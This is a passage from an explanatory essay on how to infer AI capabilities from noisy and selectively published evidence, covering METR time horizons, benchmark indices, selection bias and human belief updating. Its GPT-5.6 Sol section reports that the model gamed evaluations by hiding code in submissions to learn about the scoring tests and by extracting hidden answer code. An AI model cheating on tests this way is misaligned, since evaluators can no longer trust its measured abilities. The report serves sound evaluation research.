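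METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. When times are this noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, METR adds more noise, measures how the horizon changes and extrapolates back to zero noise. Using four different curves, it got corrected horizons between about 7 and 8 hours for Opus 4.6. METR warns against relying on these figures, because similar amounts of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

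Most of these variants stay inside the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But the variants skew below the headline figure, so a reader who sees 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66 should put more probability below 12 than the interval alone would suggest.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's line with a curve that has the same shape for every AI, and tested it on tasks they had not used to fit it. Their estimates beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the result is weaker evidence for preferring their figures at the frontier.

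They also found partial support for the original chart. Their model gives each AI an ability score before converting it into hours. Once rescaled, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the horizons their model produced. METR's numbers may therefore reflect the relative ability of AIs well even where the conversion into human hours is wrong.

### Extrapolating past the longest task

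A fitted curve can produce a number for any task length, including untested ones. For Opus 4.6, METR's formula gives a 22% chance of success on a 100-hour task. A model with the same 50% horizon of 12 hours, but a constant risk of failure for each hour of human work, gives 0.3%. The tasks in the suite stop at 30 hours, so they can't test either prediction directly.

Several analysts have tried to settle the matter by studying how the risk of failure changes as an AI works through a task. Because the overall success curve falls more slowly than a constant risk would imply, some concluded that AIs become less likely to fail the further they get. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow.

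When a test suite mixes easy and hard tasks, the average failure rate among unfinished tasks can fall over time even if the rate within each task stays constant. If half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 2 per hour, the average starts at 1.05 per hour. After two hours, an AI will have failed nearly all of the hard tasks, so the ones it is still working on are mostly easy, and the average has fallen to 0.14 per hour.

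Zhao's check compares a model's 80% horizon on METR's curve with its 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a constant or rising risk within each task. If it is less than a quarter, the curve is also compatible with a falling risk. For Opus 4.6 the fraction is about a tenth, so the curve is compatible with all three.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If an AI passes the same tasks every time and fails the others every time, its failures depend mainly on differences between tasks. Zhao compared the curve for passing a task once with the curve for passing it twice. For five frontier models in an older version of METR's data, the comparison was evidence against a risk of failure that stays constant or falls on average. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both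 results assume that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data because each task has only one length.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found a similar ambiguity in the trend over time. Its four models fit the existing results equally well, but their forecasts of future time horizons differed widely.

### Longer tasks, rougher human times

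The direct remedy is to add harder tasks, as METR did in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and given without an uncertainty interval.

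A 40-hour working week is two and a half times the old limit. The longer suite brings such results within range, but Faisal adds that its human times are mostly estimates. If they are as imprecise as the old suite's estimates, a task labelled 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Averaging over many tasks would reduce random errors, but it would not correct a shared tendency to overestimate long jobs. Evaluators have to choose between a suite that is too short and one whose task lengths are less certain.

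A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had raised the separate concern that difficulty might not keep rising steadily with the time tasks take humans beyond the tested range. It might flatten again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes. In that case, a doubling from 20 to 40 hours could require much less improvement than a doubling from 5 to 10 hours.

The new suite also includes work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. According to Faisal, METR's grades for the task still improved over a year, from "clearly below the bar" for every model to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

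Results from the checkable tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who estimated real-world time horizons from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Readers who apply a week-long horizon to all week-long jobs are extrapolating to different kinds of tasks as well as longer ones.

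### Runs whose score is disputed

Sometimes evaluators can't agree on how to score certain runs. In a hypothetical test of 100 runs, a model clearly passes 50 and clearly fails 30. In the other 20, it produces the right output, but by a method the rules may not allow.

The success rate is 50% if all 20 disputed runs are failures and 70% if all are passes. These worst-case bounds hold whatever the reason for the dispute. Bounding a score this way follows the logic of conservative updating.

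Dropping the disputed runs gives 50 passes out of 80, or 62.5%. This assumes that the disputed runs would have the same pass rate as the others, with 12.5 passes among the 20. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, and it would fail if the model cheated mainly when it was stuck. If evaluators were confident that the model could have solved at most half of the disputed tasks honestly, the range would narrow to 50–60%, which excludes 62.5%.

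The bounds of 50% and 70% account only for the disputed scores, and chance adds further uncertainty. With 100 runs, a 95% interval around 50% extends down to about 40%, and one around 70% extends up to about 78%. To allow for both sources of uncertainty, an evaluator should report a range of roughly 40–78%.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard supporting software. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

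METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest. Because the curve is shallow, differences in scores become proportionally larger when evaluators convert them into hours. With a slope like Opus 4.6's, raising success at a given task length from 50% to 70% multiplies the horizon by about four. Discarding runs was more harmful here than in the invented example, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

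The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are only approximate bounds on what the model could do without cheating. Reviewers may have missed some cheating, in which case the lower figure is too high. They may also have flagged legitimate solutions. METR says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the gap between the two figures depends partly on the evaluator's wording.

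The three figures also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure comes closest to measuring what the model was shown to achieve within the rules. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets a passing mark by any means. The first figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether the model can do research. Someone worried about a model breaking out of its test environment would find the cheating itself informative, though hours of human work are a poor unit for measuring it.

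METR said none of these numbers was a robust measurement, but it still drew a conclusion from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

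A rough calculation shows that the outside evidence dominates because the measurement is so imprecise. Suppose a reader's prior for GPT-5.6 Sol is again centred on 16 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling. The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours implies an error of about 2.5 doublings, so the measurement gets only 14% of the weight. If she centres the measurement on 71 hours, her median rises to about 20 hours. If she centres it on the interval's geometric midpoint, about 385 hours, her median rises to about 25 hours.

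Her answer is then only as accurate as her prior. A trend would miss a sudden jump in ability, which is one of the things evaluators most want to detect. OpenAI also supplied the benchmark scores, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks might cheat on other tests too. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. It said that it had changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

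Rerunning the disputed tasks with the loopholes closed would help more than a better rule for scoring the old runs. Each new run would be an ordinary pass or failure, so the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours would shrink without anyone having to guess what the model could have done without the loopholes.

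## Estimating a capability from a few published benchmarks

METR's own tasks gave no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR relied on the model's scores on other benchmarks. Outside readers routinely do the same, because a new AI model usually arrives with a handful of scores, and independent measurements take weeks or are never made. The developer chooses which scores to publish, and two models rarely have the same set. Readers therefore need a way to compare results from different tests and to allow for how the developer chose them.

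### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response models, like the one that analysts fitted to METR's runs, come from educational testing, where pupils often sit different exams. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies them to AI, treating AI systems as the examinees and games or other problems as the questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a version in which each "question" is a whole benchmark:

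score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the AI model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When *C* and *D* are equal, the formula gives a score of 50%. The discrimination α determines how sharply the score rises with ability. It is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then lets the model solve many more of them. METR's success curve has the same S shape, but it uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task instead of an estimated difficulty.

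Suppose a reader expects a new model to have an ability of 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The developer publishes one score, 70% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a discrimination of 3. Solving the formula for *C* gives:

*C* = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α = 2.0 + 0.85 / 3 = 2.28

Real scores scatter around the curve. If the typical error is 10 percentage points, that corresponds to about 0.16 units of ability here. Weighting by precision, as in the time-horizon example, gives the prior 22% of the weight and the score 78%. Her new estimate is 2.22, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

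She can now use the score to forecast a result that wasn't reported. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and the same discrimination, her central forecast rises from 18% to 30%.

She would learn less from the same 70% if the benchmark had a discrimination of only 1. Her estimate would be almost the same, at 2.24, but its standard deviation would be 0.25, hardly better than the 0.3 she started with. Easy benchmarks are also uninformative. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.0 and a discrimination of 3, models with abilities of 2.0 and 2.3 would be expected to score 95% and 98%, and a three-point gap is well within the error. A near-perfect score therefore gives little more than a lower bound on ability.

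### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each AI model's benchmark scores into one number. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, so the scale needs a fixed point. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0. On that scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. Epoch's public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

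To give the units a practical meaning, Ho and colleagues related ability to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining benchmarks therefore helps, but the horizon grows exponentially with ability, so an estimate of *C* that is only 0.1 too high makes the estimated horizon 45% too long. The ten strongest models in the paper had *C* values within about 0.2 of one another, which corresponds to a factor of two in the horizon.

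Some of the remaining error comes from specialisation, which a single number can't represent. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A reader who sees only programming scores for a Claude model would probably overestimate its general ability.

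New benchmarks cause a different error. At first nearly every model scores close to zero on them, and it is hard to tell from scores at the flat end of the curve where the 50% point lies. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high. If so, their ability estimate for the first model to do well on one of these benchmarks is also too high, because it rises with the benchmark's estimated difficulty.

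### Four abilities instead of one

An August 2026 Bayesian extension of the index includes groups of humans as test-takers. Most humans solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks but do little better than chance on GPQA. Many AI models do well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI, and a single ability scale can't account for both patterns.

The extension models every test-taker as having four abilities, labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "Legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

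Four abilities need more data than one, and there isn't much. Scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six scores for each test-taker. When the analysts fitted the table without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on different sets of axes. They then added two priors about order:

- A domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. This is a fixed rule.
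- Each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the one before. The scores can override this.

With only the rule about humans, the runs still split between two sets of axes. With both priors, they agreed on the axes, and the result predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did. But four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. The best AI models have probably passed the average human on fluid intelligence according to the other six runs, but not according to these four.

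Because the table has so few scores, some of its estimates come almost entirely from the priors. For example, humans lead on Legacy QA, but no current frontier model has been scored on the tests that define that axis. The second prior, which assumes that new releases improve, also matters for anyone using the index to track progress. If a new release has only two or three scores, part of its estimated improvement comes from that assumption.

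### Small samples within one evaluation

A single evaluation can also produce little data, especially when one attempt at a task costs hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software package from AISI for this case. Evaluation data is nested, with repeated attempts at each question, several questions in each subfield, and several subfields in each field. A hierarchical model estimates the success rate in every group and how much the groups differ. Through partial pooling, it also uses data from the other groups to improve each group's estimate.

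Suppose an AI model averages 60% across a family of reasoning tests, and its true rates on them typically differ from that average by 8 points. On another test in the family, it gets 9 out of 10 questions right. A score on ten questions has a sampling error of about 15 points, so the estimate of its true rate on that test rises only from 60% to 66%. If the model had got 90 out of 100 right, the estimate would be 82%.

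According to Luettgau and colleagues, the method gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, while a conventional t-test needs at least 20 to 30 in each group. They also object to comparing a single score with a safety threshold. If the threshold is 25%, few people would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% dangerous. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold. If a model answers 4 out of 20 questions correctly, and we assume beforehand that every rate is equally likely, there is a 37% probability that its true rate is above 25%, even though it scored 20%.

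*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of tasks. On an agentic benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than bootstrap estimates. NIST, the US standards institute, found a more modest benefit from a closely related kind of model, which gave similar estimates of accuracy and more efficient estimates of uncertainty but required more assumptions about the data.

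If a developer omits a test from the reasoning family, the hierarchical model fills in the family's average, 60%, which again assumes that scores are missing at random.

### Two time horizons from seven scores

In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict METR's time horizons for two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, before METR published them. The forecaster's Twitter followers guessed 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex.

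The forecaster then extended Epoch's index to cover ten difficult benchmarks and related ability to METR's horizons for eight recent models. Codex had three usable scores, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro and Cybench. Opus had four, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and a version of SWE-Bench Verified. Ho and colleagues' rule would have excluded Codex. The only benchmark the two models had in common was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%.

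The estimate for Codex was close to the crowd's, but the one for Opus was much higher, mostly because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, which the forecaster considered the hardest of the ten benchmarks. The forecaster distrusted the Opus estimate, suspecting that both companies had published the benchmarks that suited them. Anthropic's results, for instance, didn't include a SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic's earlier models had also fallen slightly short of such predictions, while several of OpenAI's had exceeded them. The forecaster settled on about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

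Shortly afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. The new data lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. This moved the estimate for Codex slightly above the one for Opus, although neither model had any new scores. The estimate for Gemini was 11 hours.

In the formula, lowering *D* by 0.3 for a given score lowers the implied *C* by 0.3, which would cut the predicted horizon to a third under Ho and colleagues' conversion. If the benchmark is one of four with equal weight, the estimate of *C* falls by 0.075 and the horizon by 24%. With so few scores for each model, an estimate can change substantially when another company publishes its results.

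METR added both models to its chart on 20 February. It first estimated Opus's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, and its March correction reduced this to just under 12. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports that METR's estimate for Codex was roughly 6.5 hours. That estimate appears to predate the correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected figure should be between about 5.2 and 6.5 hours.

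| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's guess | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Forecaster's guess, before Gemini's scores | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours |
| Measured, February | about 14.5 hours | about 6.5 hours |
| Measured, after the March correction | about 12 hours | about 5.2 to 6.5 hours |

The crowd ranked the two models in the wrong order. The forecaster initially ranked them correctly but reversed the order because of Gemini's scores. Both expected a gap of less than an hour, but METR's estimates differed by a factor of about two.

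This outcome is too little evidence to judge the method, because METR's interval for Opus was wide enough to include every forecast. If the error is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, METR's result favours the forecaster's 8.7 hours over the crowd's 7.9 by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The crowd's forecast was closer than the forecaster's to METR's lower figure for its private tasks.

### The best of several scores

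The forecaster's discount for cherry-picking was a guess. A simple calculation gives an idea of how large such a discount should be. Suppose a developer runs several benchmarks that measure the same ability with equal and independent errors, and publishes only the best result. The expected exaggeration depends on how many it ran:

| Benchmarks run | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations of the noise |
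|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

In the earlier example, the reader saw a score of 70%, with noise equivalent to about 0.16 units of ability. If that score was the best of five, it probably overstates ability by about 0.18 units, enough to double a time horizon predicted from it. Correcting for this lowers her estimate of ability from 2.22 to about 2.09, and her forecast for the unreported benchmark from 30% to 22%.

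Publishing several scores doesn't remove selection bias. If a developer publishes the best three of ten scores, their average is still about 1.07 standard deviations too high. A reader who assumed the three were chosen at random would calculate a standard error of 0.58 standard deviations, so the bias is nearly twice that standard error.

The reporting mechanism includes the number of unpublished benchmarks, which readers seldom know. A rough estimate still helps, because the exaggeration grows slowly with that number. If a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the highest score, a reader who assumes it ran five overestimates the capability by 0.38 standard deviations, while one who assumes no selection overestimates it by 1.54. Readers will underestimate the capability if the developer publishes its lowest scores, as one that wants to stay below a capability threshold might.

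An evaluator can limit this kind of selection by setting its conditions for publication in advance. METR says it publishes a time horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it can stand behind. Under that rule, publication doesn't depend on whether the result flatters the developer. It may still depend on the model's ability, because a model near the limit of the task suite is more likely to produce an estimate that METR can't stand behind. METR also has limited capacity, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, the chart had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

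### Correcting for selection

Economists have a standard method for data that people report selectively, which James Heckman published in 1979. It uses one equation for whether a result appears and another for the result itself, and lets their errors be correlated. Applied to benchmarks, the average published score is:

E[score | published] = *f*(*x*) + ρσ · φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the score we would expect with no selection, given what we know about the AI model and the benchmark, and σ is the size of the noise. Φ(*z*) is the probability of publication under a normal curve, and φ(*z*) is the height of that curve at *z*. The correlation ρ measures how much more likely unexpectedly good results are to be published. When σ is 10 points and ρ is 0.5, a published score is on average 4 points too high if it had a 50% chance of publication, and 7.6 points too high if it had a 16% chance.

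ρ is hard to estimate because nobody sees the unpublished scores. The analyst needs an instrument, which is something that affects whether a developer reports a score but not the score itself. For example, two benchmarks may be equally hard, but developers often skip one because it takes a long time to set up. If comparable AI models have higher published scores on that benchmark, this suggests that developers make the effort mainly when they expect a good result. Without an instrument, the same facts about the model and the benchmark predict both reporting and performance, so the analyst can separate selection from ability only by relying on the exact shape of the assumed normal curve.

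In the preprint *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, independent researcher Howe (2026) ran simulations with a strong correlation of 0.9 and measured how often 90% intervals contained the true value in the kinds of cases that selection usually hides. The correction raised this rate from 64.4% to 88.9% in simulations with an instrument, but only from 28.8% to 40.3% in simulations without one. Another version of the correction reached 84.7% without an instrument, but only because its intervals were very wide, and its estimates were still badly biased.

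The usual alternative is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely appear. Even when it used the true probabilities of appearing, this method covered the true value only 43.1% of the time. Reweighting can correct the mix of cases, but the cases that appear still have unusually favourable results.

Howe also tried the correction, without an instrument, on real scores from Papers with Code, a public database of machine-learning results. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ went to its limit of 1 or −1, a standard sign that the data can't determine it. The other estimates included +0.87 for a pair of image-recognition benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Taken literally, these two estimates would mean that image-recognition researchers report their unexpectedly good results and machine-translation researchers report their unexpectedly bad ones. Howe presents the figures as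 a warning about the method, not as estimates of selection.

Howe suggests page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Page limits don't look ideal for system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. Release dates don't look ideal either, because they may affect performance directly, since a model is less likely to have seen a recent benchmark in training. A regulator could create a better instrument by choosing some benchmarks at random and requiring developers to publish the results. The random choice would affect reporting but could not affect ability if developers learned of it only after training.

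### Scores from a single source

A second evaluator can expose a selected or inflated score by running the same benchmark, but few published scores are checked this way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles 101,955 published results for 5,816 AI models and 635 benchmarks. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, about 1.4% of those possible, and 98.2% of the covered pairs have results from only one party.

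Much of the collection comes from public leaderboards, so the results often don't come from the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agentic benchmark results, 12.5% of general ones and 0.8% of safety ones. The agentic figure is the most worrying for predicting time horizons, because agentic benchmarks are the most relevant to METR's tasks.

Sources often disagree where they overlap. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of them (51.9%). The share was only 7.2% for all pairs with more than one reporting party, so the rate depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. The threshold also does not account for chance variation, so some of the differences will be noise.

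Readers usually can't tell why results disagree. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% of results. This omission is serious because when McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit on FrontierMath, the average gain was larger than the 10-point error in the worked example. Readers can't correct for such a difference without knowing the limit.

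## How people update on partial evidence about AI

So far we have worked out what readers should conclude from partial evidence. To find out what people actually conclude, economists have recorded participants' beliefs before and after each piece of evidence. The experiments below don't use system cards, but they reveal habits that readers of system cards may share.

### Treating an AI like a pupil

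Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, asked whether people judge an AI as they would judge a person. They gave 414 school mathematics questions to ChatGPT and to online participants, using the participants' results to measure how hard each question was for humans. ChatGPT got 82% right and the participants 67%, but a question's difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

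In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Each participant estimated the probability of success on one question. They then saw whether ChatGPT or the person had succeeded on a different question, either easy or hard for humans, and revised their estimate.

Participants' predictions for ChatGPT averaged 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to do best on questions that humans find easy, so their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results, compared with 39% for predictions about humans. They also relied on human difficulty when updating, lowering their estimates more after a failure on an easy question and raising them more after a success on a hard one. Difficulty made a bigger difference after successes, so people may be more likely to overrate an AI that solves a hard problem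 than to dismiss one that fails an easy one.

For pupils, it is right to treat a failure on an easy question as stronger evidence of weakness than a failure on a hard one. Suppose a strong pupil gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 75% and 20%. A failure on an easy question multiplies the odds that the pupil is weak by 0.25/0.05, or 5, but a failure on a hard one multiplies them by only 2. Now suppose that how hard humans find a question doesn't affect an AI's results, so that a strong AI gets 77.5% of both kinds right and a weak one 47.5%. Any failure then multiplies the odds that the AI is weak by about 2.3. Someone who treats the AI like a pupil will update far too much on an easy failure and slightly too little on a hard one.

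Dreyfuss and Raux leave open that their participants updated correctly by Bayes' rule but used a wrong model of how AI works. Applying their model of humans to AI was a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar system, but it can still lead to poor decisions. In a theoretical model, a firm with these beliefs adopts AI too late and then uses it even for tasks that humans do better.

Judging AI by what humans find difficult is more misleading for some tasks than for others. On METR's software tasks, AI models fail more often on tasks that take humans longer, at least over the full range of task lengths, so human difficulty is a useful guide there. Before drawing a general conclusion from one embarrassing failure, a reader should find out whether human difficulty predicts AI failure in that field.

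### Advice from an unexplained source

A reader who doesn't know the reporting mechanism is in much the same position as the participants in an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), where DGP means "data-generating process". In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Roughly half of them learned nothing about the assistant. The others learned its overall accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. The 377 participants, all US residents, produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the recommendation.

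On average, participants moved 7 percentage points toward the recommendation, but the size of the move depended heavily on their prior beliefs. Those already confident of what the assistant announced hardly moved, while those confident of the opposite moved most. Kovach and colleagues estimate that "Over 21" had no effect once a participant's prior was above 62%, and that "Under 21" had none once it was below 31%.

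Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio gives a different pattern. If the assistant is three times as likely to announce "Over 21" for someone who is over 21 as for someone who isn't, a prior of 5% should rise to 14%, 50% to 75%, and 80% to 92%. Priors near the middle should move the most, and even a confident reader should become more confident.

Kovach and colleagues tested formulas for predicting people's average beliefs on data they had not used for fitting. A weighted form of inertial updating with one parameter predicted those beliefs better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule with three. Under inertial updating, people keep their prior beliefs if those beliefs already fit the statement. Individuals varied more than the averages suggest, and only 46.7% of participants passed the test for having a point beyond which confirmation no longer changed their beliefs.

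These participants were not necessarily irrational. Without a known likelihood ratio, there is no single correct answer to compare theirs with, and someone whose confident guess is contradicted may reasonably doubt her own judgement.

The same patterns appeared even among participants who had been told the assistant's error rates. So even if an evaluator publishes a likelihood ratio, which gives readers what they need to update correctly, many may not use it.

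In the three-level example, a reader who updated like the average participant could learn much less than she should from the hedge "threshold cannot be ruled out". Suppose she already gives High a probability of 0.62, Moderate 0.18 and Low 0.20. If *q* is 0.5, the hedge should raise her probability of High to 0.87, but she would treat it as something she already knew and stay at 0.62. However, the participants were guessing ages from photographs, which is a quick, low-stakes task, and a professional reading one important document may take more care.

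People also seem to infer too little from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a game in which one player could disclose or withhold information that another player had to guess. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. The guessers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because missing scores seldom turn up later. In our earlier example, where silence should raise the probability of High from 0.20 to 0.64, a typical reader might end up well below 0.64.

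### Beliefs that move in jumps

Some people may not hold finely graded probabilities. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) describes a person who uses only a few representative beliefs. The model divides the range of possible probabilities into cells and assigns one of these beliefs to each. After seeing evidence, the person works out which cell contains the correct Bayesian posterior and adopts that cell's representative belief.

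For example, a reader might divide the probability that a model is High into three cells: below 0.35, from 0.35 to 0.75, and above 0.75. Their representatives are 0.20 (her prior), 0.55 and 0.90.

| Likelihood ratio of the result | Bayesian posterior | Belief she adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

She ignores the first result and overreacts to the second, although they are nearly the same. Once she reaches 0.55, even much stronger evidence has no further effect until it moves the posterior into the next cell.

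The timing of results also matters if she updates on each one separately. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, combine to give a ratio of 4 and a posterior of 0.50, so she moves to 0.55 if she reads them together. If she reads them a month apart and keeps no record of the first, she stays at 0.20 after each. A developer could therefore release a series of mildly worrying results without changing her mind.

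More information can even make her worse off. In the earlier case, safeguards cost 10 units and releasing a High model without them does 20 units of harm. After the result with a ratio of 2.5, the expected harm is about 7.7 units, so the safeguards aren't worth their cost. But she believes the probability is 0.55, so she expects 11 units of harm and uses the safeguards, which leaves her worse off than if there had been no test.

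Jakobsen proves that people update this way if and only if they meet three conditions. First, their beliefs depend only on the likelihood ratios of the evidence. Second, if two messages would each lead them to the same belief, learning only that one of the two arrived also leads them to that belief. Third, they adopt a representative belief when the evidence exactly supports it. Experiments can test all three conditions, so the theory is falsifiable even though it can accommodate both over- and underreaction.

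If readers took their cells from a developer's threshold labels, they would update as much on a score just over a threshold as on one far beyond it, and they wouldn't update at all on a small improvement that stayed below it. Jakobsen takes no position on where the cells come from, so this is a prediction to test. The averages in the experiment with faces can't test this, because the average across hundreds of people changes smoothly even if each person's beliefs jump at a different point.

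### A forecast revised after seven weeks

Forecasters who publish their probabilities also leave a record of their prior beliefs, although no experimenter controls the evidence they see. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her 14 January forecast of the longest time horizon any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours in case progress had sped up.

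METR, where Cotra now works, published an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. After that, on 5 March, Cotra guessed that AI time horizons would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. A lognormal curve fitted to the percentiles she gave in January puts the probability of a horizon that long at less than 1%.

The 12-hour estimate can't explain all of this revision. If the estimate were exactly right and the horizon doubled every six months, it would reach about 38 hours by the end of December, which is within her original range. To exceed 100 hours by then, it would have to double about every 3.3 months. The estimate's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was only weak evidence that the horizon was doubling that fast.

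Cotra said she didn't take the number literally, and she relied partly on results from individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She also cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, and people tend to publicise the most impressive demonstrations, so these examples are less informative about an average long task.

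The year isn't over, but according to Faisal's second-hand account of METR's longer suite, recent models finish tasks that take humans about a working week. If that means a horizon of 40 hours, it equals Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is well below her March guess. She was right that her median was too low, but she may have overcorrected.

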